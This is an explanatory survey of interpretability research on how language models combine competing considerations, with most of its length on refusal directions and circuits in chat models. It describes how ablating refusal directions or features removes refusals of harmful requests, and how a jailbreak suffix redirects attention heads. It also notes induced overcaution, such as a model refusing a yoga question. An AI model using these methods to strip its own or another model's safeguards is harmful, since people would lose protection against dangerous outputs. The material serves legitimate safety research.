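# Vetoing sub-objectives inside trained neural networks: the interpretability evidence

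## What a veto would look like inside a network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights, which a training process sets by trial and correction. No engineer writes the rules that the finished network uses to choose. Large language models are neural networks that predict text, and their developers train them further to act as assistants. An assistant often has reasons both for and against doing something. For example, answering a request may be useful but also dangerous. The model's answer or refusal alone seldom shows how it combined the opposing considerations.

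A network might use additive combination, turning each consideration into a number, weighting it and summing the results into one score, so that enough of one consideration can outweigh another. It might instead use a veto, a rule under which one consideration can block an action however strongly the others favour it. The difference matters for safety because making a harmful request look more and more worthwhile will eventually get it past a sum, but never past a true veto.

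A veto also needs a sub-objective to exercise it, meaning a part of the network that scores actions or outcomes by one consideration across many contexts. Interpretability research, the study of the computations inside trained networks, can investigate whether these networks contain sub-objectives and whether any of them can block the rest.

### Two ways to combine considerations

Write a for an action and uᵢ(a) for the score that sub-objective i gives it. The additive rule chooses the action with the highest value of

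w₁u₁(a) + w₂u₂(a) + … + wₙuₙ(a),

where each weight wᵢ fixes how much its consideration counts. The sum is a scalar evaluation, a single number by which the system ranks all its options.

The veto rule needs a default action, which is what the system does when something blocks a proposed action: refusing, for instance, or staying put. The system leaves the default for a only if

uᵢ(a) ≥ τᵢ for every i,

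where τᵢ is the threshold of sub-objective i. Several actions may clear every threshold, and then the system needs some further way to choose among them. That could itself be a weighted sum, so a network could add and veto at once.

Suppose a request has a help score of 4 and a harm score of 3. The additive rule subtracts harm from help with a weight of 2, so complying scores 4 − 2 × 3 = −2. Refusing scores 0, so the rule refuses. A veto rule that tolerates harm up to a threshold of 2 also refuses, because 3 is over the threshold. If the help score rises to 7, complying scores 7 − 6 = 1 and the additive rule complies, but the veto rule still refuses, as it would at any help score. The table adds a case with little help and little harm, assuming the veto rule's only requirement for the help score is that it not be negative.

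| Help score | Harm score | Weighted sum | Additive rule | Veto rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | −2 | refuse | refuse |
| 7 | 3 | +1 | comply | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | refuse | comply |

The bottom row shows how a veto differs from a stricter additive rule. Below the threshold, harm has no effect under the veto rule, whereas every unit of harm counts against complying under the additive rule. On a graph with harm on the horizontal axis and help on the vertical axis, the border between refusing and complying is a sloped line for the additive rule and a vertical line for the veto rule.

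An additive penalty and a veto are hard to tell apart in practice. If harm has a weight of 100, a harm score of 3 subtracts 300 points, so a researcher who tries help scores up to 50 will see only refusals. The penalty also doesn't have to grow in proportion to harm. If it jumps from 0 to 1,000 as harm passes 2, it produces the same behaviour as a veto at that threshold for every help score below 1,000. If no help score in the network ever gets that high, the two rules behave identically on every possible input, and only evidence about the network's internal mechanism can distinguish them.

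### The committee that must agree

The picture of a mind as a set of parts with vetoes owes much to "Why Subagents?", a 2019 essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. It starts from the coherence theorems. According to these theorems, roughly, a system that never throws away resources must behave as if it maximised a utility function, a single scale of value. Wentworth observed that this conclusion fails for a system with incomplete preferences, which has no preference between some pairs of options and in those cases keeps what it has.

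In the essay's pizza example, an agent prefers either pepperoni or mushroom to plain cheese, and both toppings together to either alone. When it has one topping, it declines to swap it for the other, whereas an indifferent agent would swap back and forth as long as swapping was free. The agent is also safe from exploitation, because its preferences contain no cycle that would let someone charge it for a series of trades that left it with the pizza it started with.

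A committee of two behaves this way if one member cares only about pepperoni, the other cares only about mushrooms, and every change needs the consent of both. The committee accepts a move from plain cheese to pepperoni, because the mushroom member loses nothing, but the pepperoni member vetoes a move from pepperoni to mushroom. In the notation above, the pizza in hand is the default action, and each member's threshold is the value that member puts on it. Wentworth argued that such a committee can reproduce any preferences over a finite set of options, provided they contain no cycles. The number of members it needs is the "order dimension" of the preferences, which is the smallest number of separate scales such that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first ranks higher on all of them.

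Readers who replied to the essay objected that showing a committee could produce some behaviour does not show that one did. A gap in an agent's preferences might come from missing information or limits on computation, and neither requires parts with votes. One reader therefore took the committee only as a description of behaviour. Another noticed that the unanimity requirement explained the examples without any need for subagents. Wentworth conceded much of this but conjectured that selection would favour real subagents, since a search that only rearranges subagents never arrives at a design that wastes resources by going in circles. Wentworth also wanted to know whether trained networks contain them. (Wentworth later argued, with a colleague, that the members of such a committee would do better to trade their vetoes away.) Shard theory, a related proposal that training leaves a network with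 several drives that different situations activate, raises the same empirical question.

### How researchers read and change a network's internals

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, using several heads in parallel, and layers called MLPs process each token separately. The layers are connected by the residual stream, a running list of numbers, or vector, for each token. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes the stream as the sum of the original token's vector and all the layer outputs so far. The network converts the final vector into logits, one score for each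 possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

The numbers inside a running network are its activations, and a direction is a line through the space of possible activations along which some property varies. Sentiment is a harmless example. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) wrote template film reviews with either positive or negative adjectives, averaged a model's activations on each kind, and subtracted the negative average from the positive one. The result is a vector v that points from negative to positive. Four other methods gave similar directions.

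With a direction in hand, a researcher can intervene. Steering adds some multiple α of the direction to the activation h while the network runs:

h → h + αv.

Tigges and colleagues began with the opening of a glowing review and added larger and larger negative multiples. The model's continuations grew steadily more hostile and stayed mostly coherent. Ablation removes a component or a direction to see what changes. For a direction of length one, the formula is

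h → h − ⟨h, v⟩v,

where ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h extends along v. When Tigges and colleagues ablated the sentiment direction, a model sorting real film reviews lost 76% of its accuracy above chance.

A network can depend on a direction even when adding that direction does not steer it. Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, found a sentiment direction by another method and ablated it in three models, whose accuracy fell by 5.5, 15.8 and 37.2 percentage points. Ablating random directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.88 points. The largest drop was in Qwen3-8B, which fell to chance, yet adding the direction steered only Llama and Mistral models and failed on Qwen.

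Directions found this way begin with a concept the researcher already has in mind. Another approach starts from the activations and looks for their natural units, called features. Single neurons make poor units because most respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which works as long as only a few are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network meant to separate these features. It is trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

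Researchers disagree about how far to trust these dictionaries. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), reports that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with a reconstruction from 16 million features, the model performed like one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The review also reports that SAEs trained on general text lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat data had them, so a dictionary's contents depend partly on its training data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives stronger reasons for doubt. In an artificial setting where the true features were known, SAEs recovered 9% of them while accounting for 71% of the variation in the activations. On real models, dictionaries with partly random contents scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for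 fully trained ones, and worked just as well for editing behaviour. Labelling a feature "harm" is therefore a hypothesis about the network, and a successful edit using that feature is limited evidence for it.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour. For the template reviews, Tigges and colleagues traced a circuit of nine attention heads in GPT-2 small. Some heads copy the sentiment of the emotionally loaded words onto the neutral word "movie". Others read the sentiment from "movie" and from the loaded words themselves to produce the verdict at the end of the sentence.

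### Where a block could come from

The architecture is mostly additive. Attention heads add their outputs independently, layers add to the residual stream, and logits are close to a linear function of the result. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a component can therefore easily shift the gap between two logits by a fixed amount, but cannot easily multiply it. A component that subtracts 6 from the logit gap in favour of complying is a penalty, which other components can outweigh by adding 7. A veto has to stop the favourable signal from affecting the output, whatever the signal's size. That takes a nonlinearity (a step whose output is not proportional to its input) acting as a gate, an internal signal that controls whether another computation reaches the output.

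Transformers have nonlinear steps in their attention layers, their MLPs and their normalisation. An attention head distributes a fixed budget of attention over earlier tokens, so if one token takes nearly all of it, the head carries almost nothing from the others. Some newer designs add an explicit gate. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply the attention output Y, entry by entry, by a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its current state X:

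Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW).

When the gate is near zero, the output is near zero too, regardless of where the head attends, as *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) notes of a similar design. This is as clear a blocking operation as any in the architecture. Qiu and colleagues also tried a version that adds the gate signal to Y. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 6.026 with no gate, 5.821 with the additive version and 5.761 with the multiplicative one. The multiplicative version's advantage may come from the bounded range of σ rather than from multiplication, since a multiplicative gate with the additive version's activation function scored 5.822. These gates act on the output of single heads. A veto over actions would have to be built out of them, and their presence is not evidence that training has built one.

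MLPs in most current models have gates too. The commonest form, which *Prox* (2026) lists for Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral, is

(xW_up ⊙ SiLU(xW_gate)) W_down.

One half of a gated neuron computes some content, and the other half, the gate, determines how much of it passes, using a function called SiLU. For negative inputs, SiLU dips slightly below zero, to a minimum of −0.278. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) shows that a neuron with a closed gate therefore still passes a small negative multiple of its content.

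Normalisation, which rescales the whole vector before each layer, is a weaker candidate for a veto. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that have large weights but almost no direct effect on the logits, and that work by changing this scale. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that ablating three of them in GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, by over 3% but changed the prediction error by only 0.1%. Shrinking every logit together lowers the probability of the model's first choice but leaves it ranked first, so rescaling alone cannot block one particular action.

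### Four tests

Four findings together would make a good case that a network contains a veto held by a sub-objective:

1. Separate parts: researchers can change the block without changing the drive it blocks, and the drive without changing the block.
2. Survival: the blocked computation still runs while the block is in force.
3. No outbidding: more of the favoured drive does not overcome the block.
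4. Evaluation: the blocking part scores actions by what they would do, and does not merely react to a trigger such as a keyword.

Removing components one by one can miss separate parts that each act as a veto. A veto is an AND gate over approvals, since every sub-objective must approve, and equivalently an OR gate over objections, since one is enough. If two parts of a network each trigger refusal of the same request, removing either leaves the refusal in place, and a researcher who tests them singly will conclude that neither matters. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used this effect to distinguish types of gate, by cutting one or two of the connections into a component of GPT-2 small and measuring how far the output moved. In AND gates, cutting one connection did as much damage as cutting two. In OR gates, cutting one did almost nothing.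 In what the paper calls ADDER gates, where contributions sum, cutting two did much more than cutting one. ADDER gates also contributed far more to the output than the other kinds. This suggests that addition is the safer starting assumption, though the result bears only loosely on how a large model chooses between actions, because the model was small and the task was grammatical, completing a sentence with the right name.

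Ablation does not cleanly remove a component. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that setting a component's output to zero, to its average or to a value from another input pushes that output by an amount that varies from input to input and that the experimenter did not choose. If a model stops refusing after an ablation, the veto may be gone, or the push may have been large enough to override it. Pushing the output in both directions by varying amounts gives better evidence than a single ablation.

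Survival is the easiest of the four to show, but it is the weakest evidence about the combination rule, because the losing consideration also survives in a weighted sum. Survival does rule out the possibility that the network never computed the blocked answer.

Outbidding is the most direct way to tell the additive rule from the veto rule, but only within the range the researcher can reach. Strong steering pushes activations far from anything the network met in training and can ruin its output. A failure to outbid is also ambiguous, because the direction may simply be a poor way to control the behavior, as Radwan's Qwen result shows. Refusal rates can mislead too, because they count each reply as a yes or a no. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such measures can make one contributor among many look decisive because it happened to carry the total over a threshold. They calculate that adding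 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. In the worked example, the additive rule switches from refusing to complying as the help score goes from 5 to 7, as if a gate had opened, though the sum has only risen from −1 to 1. Plotting the gap between the logits for refusing and complying would show this gradual change.

The evaluation test is needed because opposition inside a network is easy to mistake for judgment. Adjacent layers of a transformer partly cancel each other's outputs, and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) suggested, but did not test, that one layer proposes candidate features and the next, with more context, rejects those that do not fit. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might propose "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might reject the wrong ones. Dam and Gopalakrishnan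 tested this hypothesis in ten models by replacing a layer's output with a random vector of the same size. In the six models with clear cancellation, 55% to 70% of it would remain if the next layer opposed the real output no more than the random vector. In three models with weak cancellation, the share was 40% to 50%, low enough to meet a criterion for refutation they had set in advance. Other comparisons gave clearer evidence against rejection. In the six models with clear cancellation, the next layer opposed vectors that resembled typical output but carried no particular token's content nearly as much as it opposed the real output. It also opposed parts of the output that hurt the model's predictions about as much as parts that helped. The method detected an artificial rejector that Dam and Gopalakrishnan planted, so it could have found a real one. Most of the opposition came from the leak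 in closed gates.

A blocking part could likewise respond to harm itself or to a word that often accompanies harm. To pass the evaluation test, it has to respond to dangerous requests that avoid the usual vocabulary and stay inactive for harmless requests that use it. A filter on the word "bomb" can block as absolutely as any veto, but it would fail this test because it would also block a recipe for bath bombs.

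## Refusal in chat models: one gate or several

A chat model that declines a request falls back on a default action, usually a short, recognisable reply such as "I can't help with that". Developers train it both to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, so researchers know in advance which objectives might conflict. They can also easily collect requests that trigger a refusal and compare them with requests that don't. This makes refusal a convenient case for studying how many parts of a network block an action and whether those parts converge.

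### A single direction in thirteen models

Most of this work starts from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues ran 13 open-weight chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on harmful and harmless instructions. For each layer and each token position after the instruction, they subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones to get a candidate direction. Each model's refusal direction is the candidate that controlled refusal best while disturbing other behaviour least.

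"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports that ablating one direction in chat models' activations sharply reduced refusals of 100 harmful test requests. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests as well. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that yoga could be dangerous. Ablation hardly changed scores on general knowledge, science and arithmetic, but accuracy dropped consistently on TruthfulQA. This test of common misconceptions includes questions about stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the topics models refuse to discuss.

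Arditi and colleagues called their work an existence proof, a narrower claim than their title might suggest, and left open what the direction represents. It could be "harm" or "danger" as easily as refusal, and later researchers measured a separate harm direction. One of their results also suggests that something besides the direction held back answers in Llama-2. The Llama-2 models come with default instructions that contain safety guidelines. With those instructions in place, the ablated models gave harmful answers to between 4% and 23% of 159 test requests, compared with 61% to 80% without them. The Qwen models showed no such gap.

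They also examined what determines the value along the direction. In Qwen 1.8B, the eight attention heads that contributed most to it normally attend to the instruction. Adding a nonsense suffix that defeats refusal shifted their attention to the suffix, and the value fell to about the level of a harmless request. In that case, refusal failed because the heads no longer picked up the harmful content. The analysis covers one suffix in one model, but it shows that a jailbreak can succeed without a stronger drive to help outweighing refusal.

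### The circuits before and after the direction

A direction can control refusal even if the model does not normally refuse through it. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, examined control and normal use separately in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They treated the network as a graph whose edges are the contributions that components make to one another's inputs. At layer 15 they measured the refusal coordinate, z = ⟨v, h⟩, which is how far the residual stream h extends along the refusal direction v. They then looked for a reconstruction circuit, the edges before layer 15 that give the coordinate its value, and a transmission circuit, the later edges that carry a change in the coordinate to the words of the reply.

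Their search compares a clean run of the model with a corrupted one. For the reconstruction circuit, the corrupted run is one with the refusal direction removed. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

F(C) = [m(C only) − m(corrupted)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)],

where m is the quantity under study and "C only" means a run in which the edges of C keep their clean values while all others take corrupted ones. A faithfulness of 100% means that the circuit alone restores everything the corruption destroyed.

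For refusal, 699 of the 260,956 candidate edges (about 0.27%) were enough to rebuild the coordinate with 98.8% faithfulness on 64 new prompts. Corrupting only those edges removed 93.9% of the coordinate's clean-to-corrupted difference.

In the next experiment, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu ablated a different set of edges, the 3,000 that scored highest individually, whether or not they formed connected paths. They then restored the clean value of the single coordinate at layer 15 and left the ablation's other effects in place. They measured the log-odds of refusal at the end of the prompt, which are positive when refusing is more likely than complying.

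| Condition | Refusal log-odds |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 4.94 |
| 3,000 top-ranked edges ablated | −9.73 |
| Same edges ablated, coordinate restored | 4.10 |
| Same edges ablated, whole layer-15 state restored | 4.94 |

Restoring one number per token recovered 94.2% of the lost signal (95% confidence interval: 90.7% to 97.6%). Ablating random sets of edges barely changed the log-odds, which stayed between 4.55 and 4.70.

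This is the best evidence for a single gate, though the design favours that result. The 3,000 edges were chosen by the ranking because they feed the coordinate, so much of the damage was bound to pass through it. The experiment shows that these edges affect refusal almost entirely through the coordinate, but not that everything a harmful request does to the model passes through it. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu acknowledge this and add that they tested one model with one measure at the end of the prompt.

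The path after layer 15 is also narrow. Steering against refusal cut the refusal rate from 98.4% to 3.1%. When the steering could spread only through a transmission circuit of 8,000 of the 194,117 later edges, refusal still fell to 9.4%. Blocking those edges kept refusal at 98.4% despite the steering. A random set of the same size transmitted none of the steering's effect.

Joining an upstream and a downstream circuit at layer 15 also reproduced refusal better than a circuit of equal size found by searching directly from input to output. With 10,699 edges each, the joined circuit had a faithfulness of 85.6% and the direct circuit 71.1%. When the model wrote free replies using only the joined circuit, it refused 90.6% of harmful requests, compared with 51.6% using only the direct one. The computation therefore seems to narrow around this layer. But the joined circuit passed on the entire layer-15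 state, so this comparison doesn't show that the narrow stage is one-dimensional.

Even if refusal depends on one coordinate, that coordinate may not act as a veto. Like the residual stream, it is a sum of contributions from earlier components, so weak signs of harm from several components could together cause a refusal that none would cause alone. The total could then act in later layers as an ordinary penalty, weighed against helpfulness. To tell a penalty from a veto, a researcher would have to hold the coordinate fixed and strengthen the drive to help, but these experiments changed the coordinate itself.

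### Sycophancy lacks a comparable bottleneck

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu repeated the analysis for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Steering along a sycophancy direction at layer 20 lowered the average score from a judging model from 80.2 to 38.7. A transmission circuit of only 2,998 edges carried nearly all of that effect, lowering the score to 39.4, so sycophancy looks as simple as refusal when judged by steering alone.

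The results differ when the sycophancy comes from an instruction. The researchers ran the same questions with an instruction to be sycophantic and with an instruction not to be, then replaced parts of the activations in the sycophantic run with values from the other run. Replacing only the coordinate along the chosen direction removed 29.7% of the instruction's shift in preference towards sycophantic answers. Replacing everything except that coordinate removed 48.5%, and replacing the whole layer-20 state removed 80.8%. The chosen direction therefore explains less than a third of the change, although it is an effective way to control the behaviour. The circuit upstream of the direction was also broader. The largest connected circuit tested had 14,656 edges and a faithfulness of 77.1%, still below the researchers' 85% standard.

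The contrast is real, but the two experiments are not fully comparable. The refusal experiment repaired damage to edges chosen for their effect on the coordinate, while the sycophancy experiment exchanged states between two undamaged runs. A fairer comparison would exchange the refusal coordinate between matched harmful and harmless requests, and the coordinate might then explain less than 94.2% of refusal.

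### Cones and independent directions

Finding one direction that controls refusal doesn't rule out others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for them by optimisation instead of averaging activations. They required that adding more of a direction should make refusal steadily more likely, and that ablating it should stop refusals of harmful requests without changing replies to harmless ones. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found whole regions of such directions. Each region is a concept cone,

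{λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ : every λᵢ ≥ 0, not all zero},

built from basis vectors bᵢ at right angles to one another. Cones of up to five dimensions worked in every model tested. The weakest directions got worse as dimensions were added, but less so in larger models.

A five-dimensional cone need not mean five gates. When r and v are at right angles, removing v from an activation leaves its extent along r unchanged, since

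⟨r, h − ⟨h, v⟩v⟩ = ⟨r, h⟩.

Removing one direction leaves an orthogonal direction intact only at the point of removal, because later layers are nonlinear and can make one depend on the other. Wollschläger and colleagues found a second refusal direction orthogonal to the original, and ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. Two directions in a cone may therefore be two places to interfere with the same mechanism.

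They therefore introduced a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are independent if ablating one doesn't change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction at any layer. Several refusal directions met this condition, and each affected refusal far more than random vectors did, though each new direction they found had a weaker effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together prevented more refusals, with little gain beyond four. Ablating four prevented more refusals than ablating the original direction alone.

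These results count against a single gate, but they don't fit redundant vetoes either, because removing just one direction had a partial effect. Removing more directions increased the effect, which looks more like the directions' contributions adding up. But each direction might instead be a complete gate for different requests, and an average refusal rate can hide this. Wollschläger and colleagues also note that they optimised every direction towards the same target replies, so the directions may not capture fully distinct mechanisms.

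### Different reasons to refuse

Besides dangerous requests, models decline ones that lack necessary information, ask for something the model can't do, or assume that it has a body. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Safety refusals clustered together, separately from refusals over missing information or ability.

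Despite these differences, adding almost any of the directions raised refusals of harmful and benign requests together, in most cases to over 90% of both. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which raised refusals of harmful requests to only 50% in Qwen. The style of refusal varied by direction. One produced moral objections, another reminders that the model is not human, and a third terse expressions of confusion.

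Ablation showed more separation between refusal categories. Removing the safety direction suppressed safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the time in the other categories. On a test set that mixed the categories, removing this direction stopped only 2% to 14% of refusals, depending on the model. Removing a single direction computed from all 11 categories stopped 70% to 87%.

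Geometry helps explain why the mixed direction worked so much better. If 11 directions all had cosines of 0.5 with one another, their average would have a cosine of about 0.74 with each. If they were all at right angles, that cosine would be only 0.30, and ablating the average would barely change any of them. The broad effect of the mixed direction therefore suggests that all the categories share a component.

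Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues also found a small core of features active in every category and many others specific to certain topics or styles. They examined only the token just before the reply, when the model has presumably finished most of its assessment. Features that detect particular reasons for refusing could be more distinct at earlier tokens.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared Gemma-2-9B's refusals of requests for dangerous information with its refusals of requests for its hidden instructions. At layer 20 of 42, the directions for the two categories were about 75° apart. Ablating 250 features aligned with the danger direction lowered refusals of dangerous requests from 100% to 55% and left the other category at 100%. Ablating 250 features aligned with the hidden-instructions direction lowered refusals in that category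 to 35% and left dangerous requests at 95%. This is the double separation that the test for separate parts requires, but it shows that the two blocks are separate from each other, not that either is separate from the drive it opposes.

The drop to 35% overstates how much more the model complied. A judging model classified most of the responses that replaced refusals as evasions. On a five-point scale of compliance, the average rose by only 0.20, and the confidence interval included zero.

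Khindkar and Povarova repeated the ablations at three depths to find out whether these were two circuits or two detectors feeding one refusal mechanism. The table shows how much compliance rose.

| Layer | Danger features removed: dangerous requests | Danger features removed: hidden instructions | Hidden-instructions features removed: hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | +0.05 | not listed | +0.35 |
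| 20 | +0.85 | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| 31 | +0.75 | +0.65 | +0.20 |

They read the different profiles as support for two circuits. The evidence is thin because it covers only three layers, with 20 or fewer prompts per category, and the effects in the final column are small. The result at layer 31 fits at least as well with two detectors that feed one late mechanism for phrasing refusals. Danger features that affected only dangerous requests at layer 20 affected both categories at layer 31, where the strongest of them concerned apologies and warnings.

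Circuits for refusing different kinds of harm also overlap heavily. In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) ranked the MLP output channels of Llama-3.1-8B by their importance to refusing requests about crime, hate, health advice, legal advice and sexual content, and kept the top 20% for each category. The Jaccard overlap between two sets (the channels they share divided by the channels in either) averaged 0.571 and ranged from 0.540 to 0.609. On average, two categories shared about 73% of their channels, whereas random sets of this size would share 20%. Kasliwal and colleagues interpret this as one largely common subnetwork rather than five mechanisms.

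Training only the crime channels to refuse more also raised refusal in other categories, from 50% to 90% on health prompts and from 65% to 100% on legal ones. But refusal can be strengthened through other channels too. On crime prompts, training the lowest-ranked channels raised refusal from 42.2% to 65.0%, while training the highest-ranked raised it to 83.6%. The ranking also relied on stock refusals and stock acceptances, so part of the overlap may reflect shared phrasing rather than a shared judgment of harm.

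### Wording, warnings and backups

Removing a refusal doesn't always produce a harmful answer. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) found that 50 of the 350,208 MLP neurons in Qwen3-4B, all in the last fifth of the model, strongly affect the first word of a refusal. Ablating them shrank the gap between the logits for refusing and agreeing by 64% and changed the form of the reply on 80% of 520 harmful requests. Only three replies complied, all with disclaimers. In 57% of cases, the model dropped its stock refusal and warned that the act was illegal or unethical. It still gave these warnings after 500 neurons were ablated.

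The neurons therefore control a refusal template, and something else still keeps the model from giving harmful help. In a smaller test in the same paper, however, 12 of 14 refusals became compliance, judged on the first 60 tokens. The two results agree only if the smaller test counted some warnings as compliance.

Within the group, 22 neurons promote refusal and 28 suppress agreement. Ablating both subgroups together had an effect within 12.6% of the sum of their separate effects. Their effects are therefore roughly additive, although neurons so close to the output could hardly combine in any other way.

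A second search, using prompts about suicide, found a set of neurons, 66% of which were also in the general set. The most important neuron in the general set was not among the top 500 for suicide. When Liu and colleagues ablated the general set, replies to 7 of 17 suicide prompts changed from unclear to refusals, so removing part of the general refusal mechanism strengthened refusal on suicide. The layout of these mechanisms also depends on the model family. Ablating 50 neurons reduced the logit gap by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B but did not reduce it in Gemma-2-9B.

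*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a similarly narrow link to wording. It breaks a small model's refusal direction into sparse-autoencoder features and reports that only one writes the opening token that carries the causal effect. An apology feature was active in 97% of refusals, yet the model never apologised, even when the researchers amplified that feature. The feature would have looked like a good candidate for the gate if they had recorded only when it was active. The autoencoder captured half of the variation in the activations, so its list of features is provisional.

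Some of the features that produce refusal may become active only after others are removed. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for sets of features whose removal ended refusal. Of the features they found, 77 of 110 in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma were inactive on the prompts tested. When they ablated only the active features instead of the full set, the number of requests on which refusal failed, out of 861, fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. They concluded that dormant features become active when earlier ones are removed and take over their function.

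Backups of this kind differ from two parallel vetoes, which would both be active before any intervention. The evidence for backups is weakened by the possibility that large ablations may have switched on some silent features just by disturbing the models in general ways. Most of the features in both models seemed to concern punctuation and programming constructs, and only some concerned harm or violence.

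### Many detectors and one final path

The evidence for one gate and the evidence for several can both be right if they describe different stages. Many detectors may respond to different reasons for refusing and feed a common path that leads to the reply. This account requires earlier features that causally activate the refusal direction, and *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lee and colleagues that traced such features. The account would also explain why Joad and colleagues could induce refusal with almost any category's direction but could not remove refusal in every category by ablating the safety direction. A signal added anywhere upstream can trigger the common path, and the remaining sources can still trigger it after one is removed.

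Each arrangement predicts a different result when researchers remove one part.

| Arrangement | Effect of removing one part | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Several detectors, one final path | Losing a detector affects only the requests it alone catches; losing the path affects all | Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu; Joad and colleagues |
| A separate circuit for each category | Only that category changes, at every depth | Khindkar and Povarova, at layer 20 but not 31 |
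| Parallel vetoes on the same request | Nothing changes until every veto is gone | No clear case |
| Contributions that add up | The logit gap shrinks for every request, and borderline ones change first | Wollschläger and colleagues; Liu and colleagues |
| Dormant backups | Little changes, and silent features become active | Prakash and colleagues |

A network can mix these arrangements. For example, detectors might add their outputs to a common coordinate, and some of them might have backups. The final path may also control only the stock wording of a refusal. In Qwen3-4B, that wording disappeared in most cases, but harmful answers remained rare. The number of gates therefore depends on whether one counts what stops the model from agreeing to a request or what stops it from giving harmful help.

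The restoration experiment in Qwen2.5-7B suggests a direct way to test for a common path. A researcher could disable the components that recognise requests for hidden instructions, then restore only the coordinate found with dangerous requests. This should bring back refusals of requests for hidden instructions if both categories use the same path, but make little difference if they use separate circuits.

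## What the refusal decision reads: harm, moral judgment and the model's own reasoning

A gate that blocks harmful requests may still fail the evaluation test, because refusal training could have tied it to alarming words instead of harm. Researchers have tested this by measuring a model's recognition of harm separately from its refusal, then tracing which internal information the refusal depends on.

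### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Chat software adds a few tokens after the user's last word to mark the end of the user's turn. When Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, removed these tokens, models refused far fewer harmful requests. This suggested that the refusal often forms at these tokens, so the researchers compared activations at the last token of the instruction and the last token of the whole input.

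Zhao and colleagues used the model's mistakes to test whether each token position encodes harm or refusal, because the two coincide in requests that the model handles correctly. They formed one reference cluster from refused harmful requests and another from answered harmless requests, then checked which was closer to the harmful requests that the model answered and to the harmless requests that it refused. At the last instruction token, these mistakes grouped by harm, so harmful requests that the model answered lay near other harmful requests. At the final token, the mistakes grouped by behaviour, and the same requests lay near the harmless ones that the model answered.

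There is another explanation for the second pattern. The final token might also encode harm, and the model might simply have misjudged these requests. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues took a harm direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second, and steered with each. In Llama 2 the two directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1, yet adding either one makes the model refuse harmless requests. The researchers therefore needed a task in which recognising harm and refusing would produce different words. They appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

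| Request | No steering | Harm direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The cake example is weak evidence about the refusal direction, because "No" is both the correct answer and the kind of word that direction promotes. The bomb example is more informative. If adding the direction made the request seem more harmful, the answer would have stayed "Certainly", but it changed to "No", as it would if the direction promoted refusal words directly. A reader objected that answering "No" to a question is not a refusal, and Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting refusal tokens. That fits the earlier evidence that part of the refusal mechanism controls only the wording.

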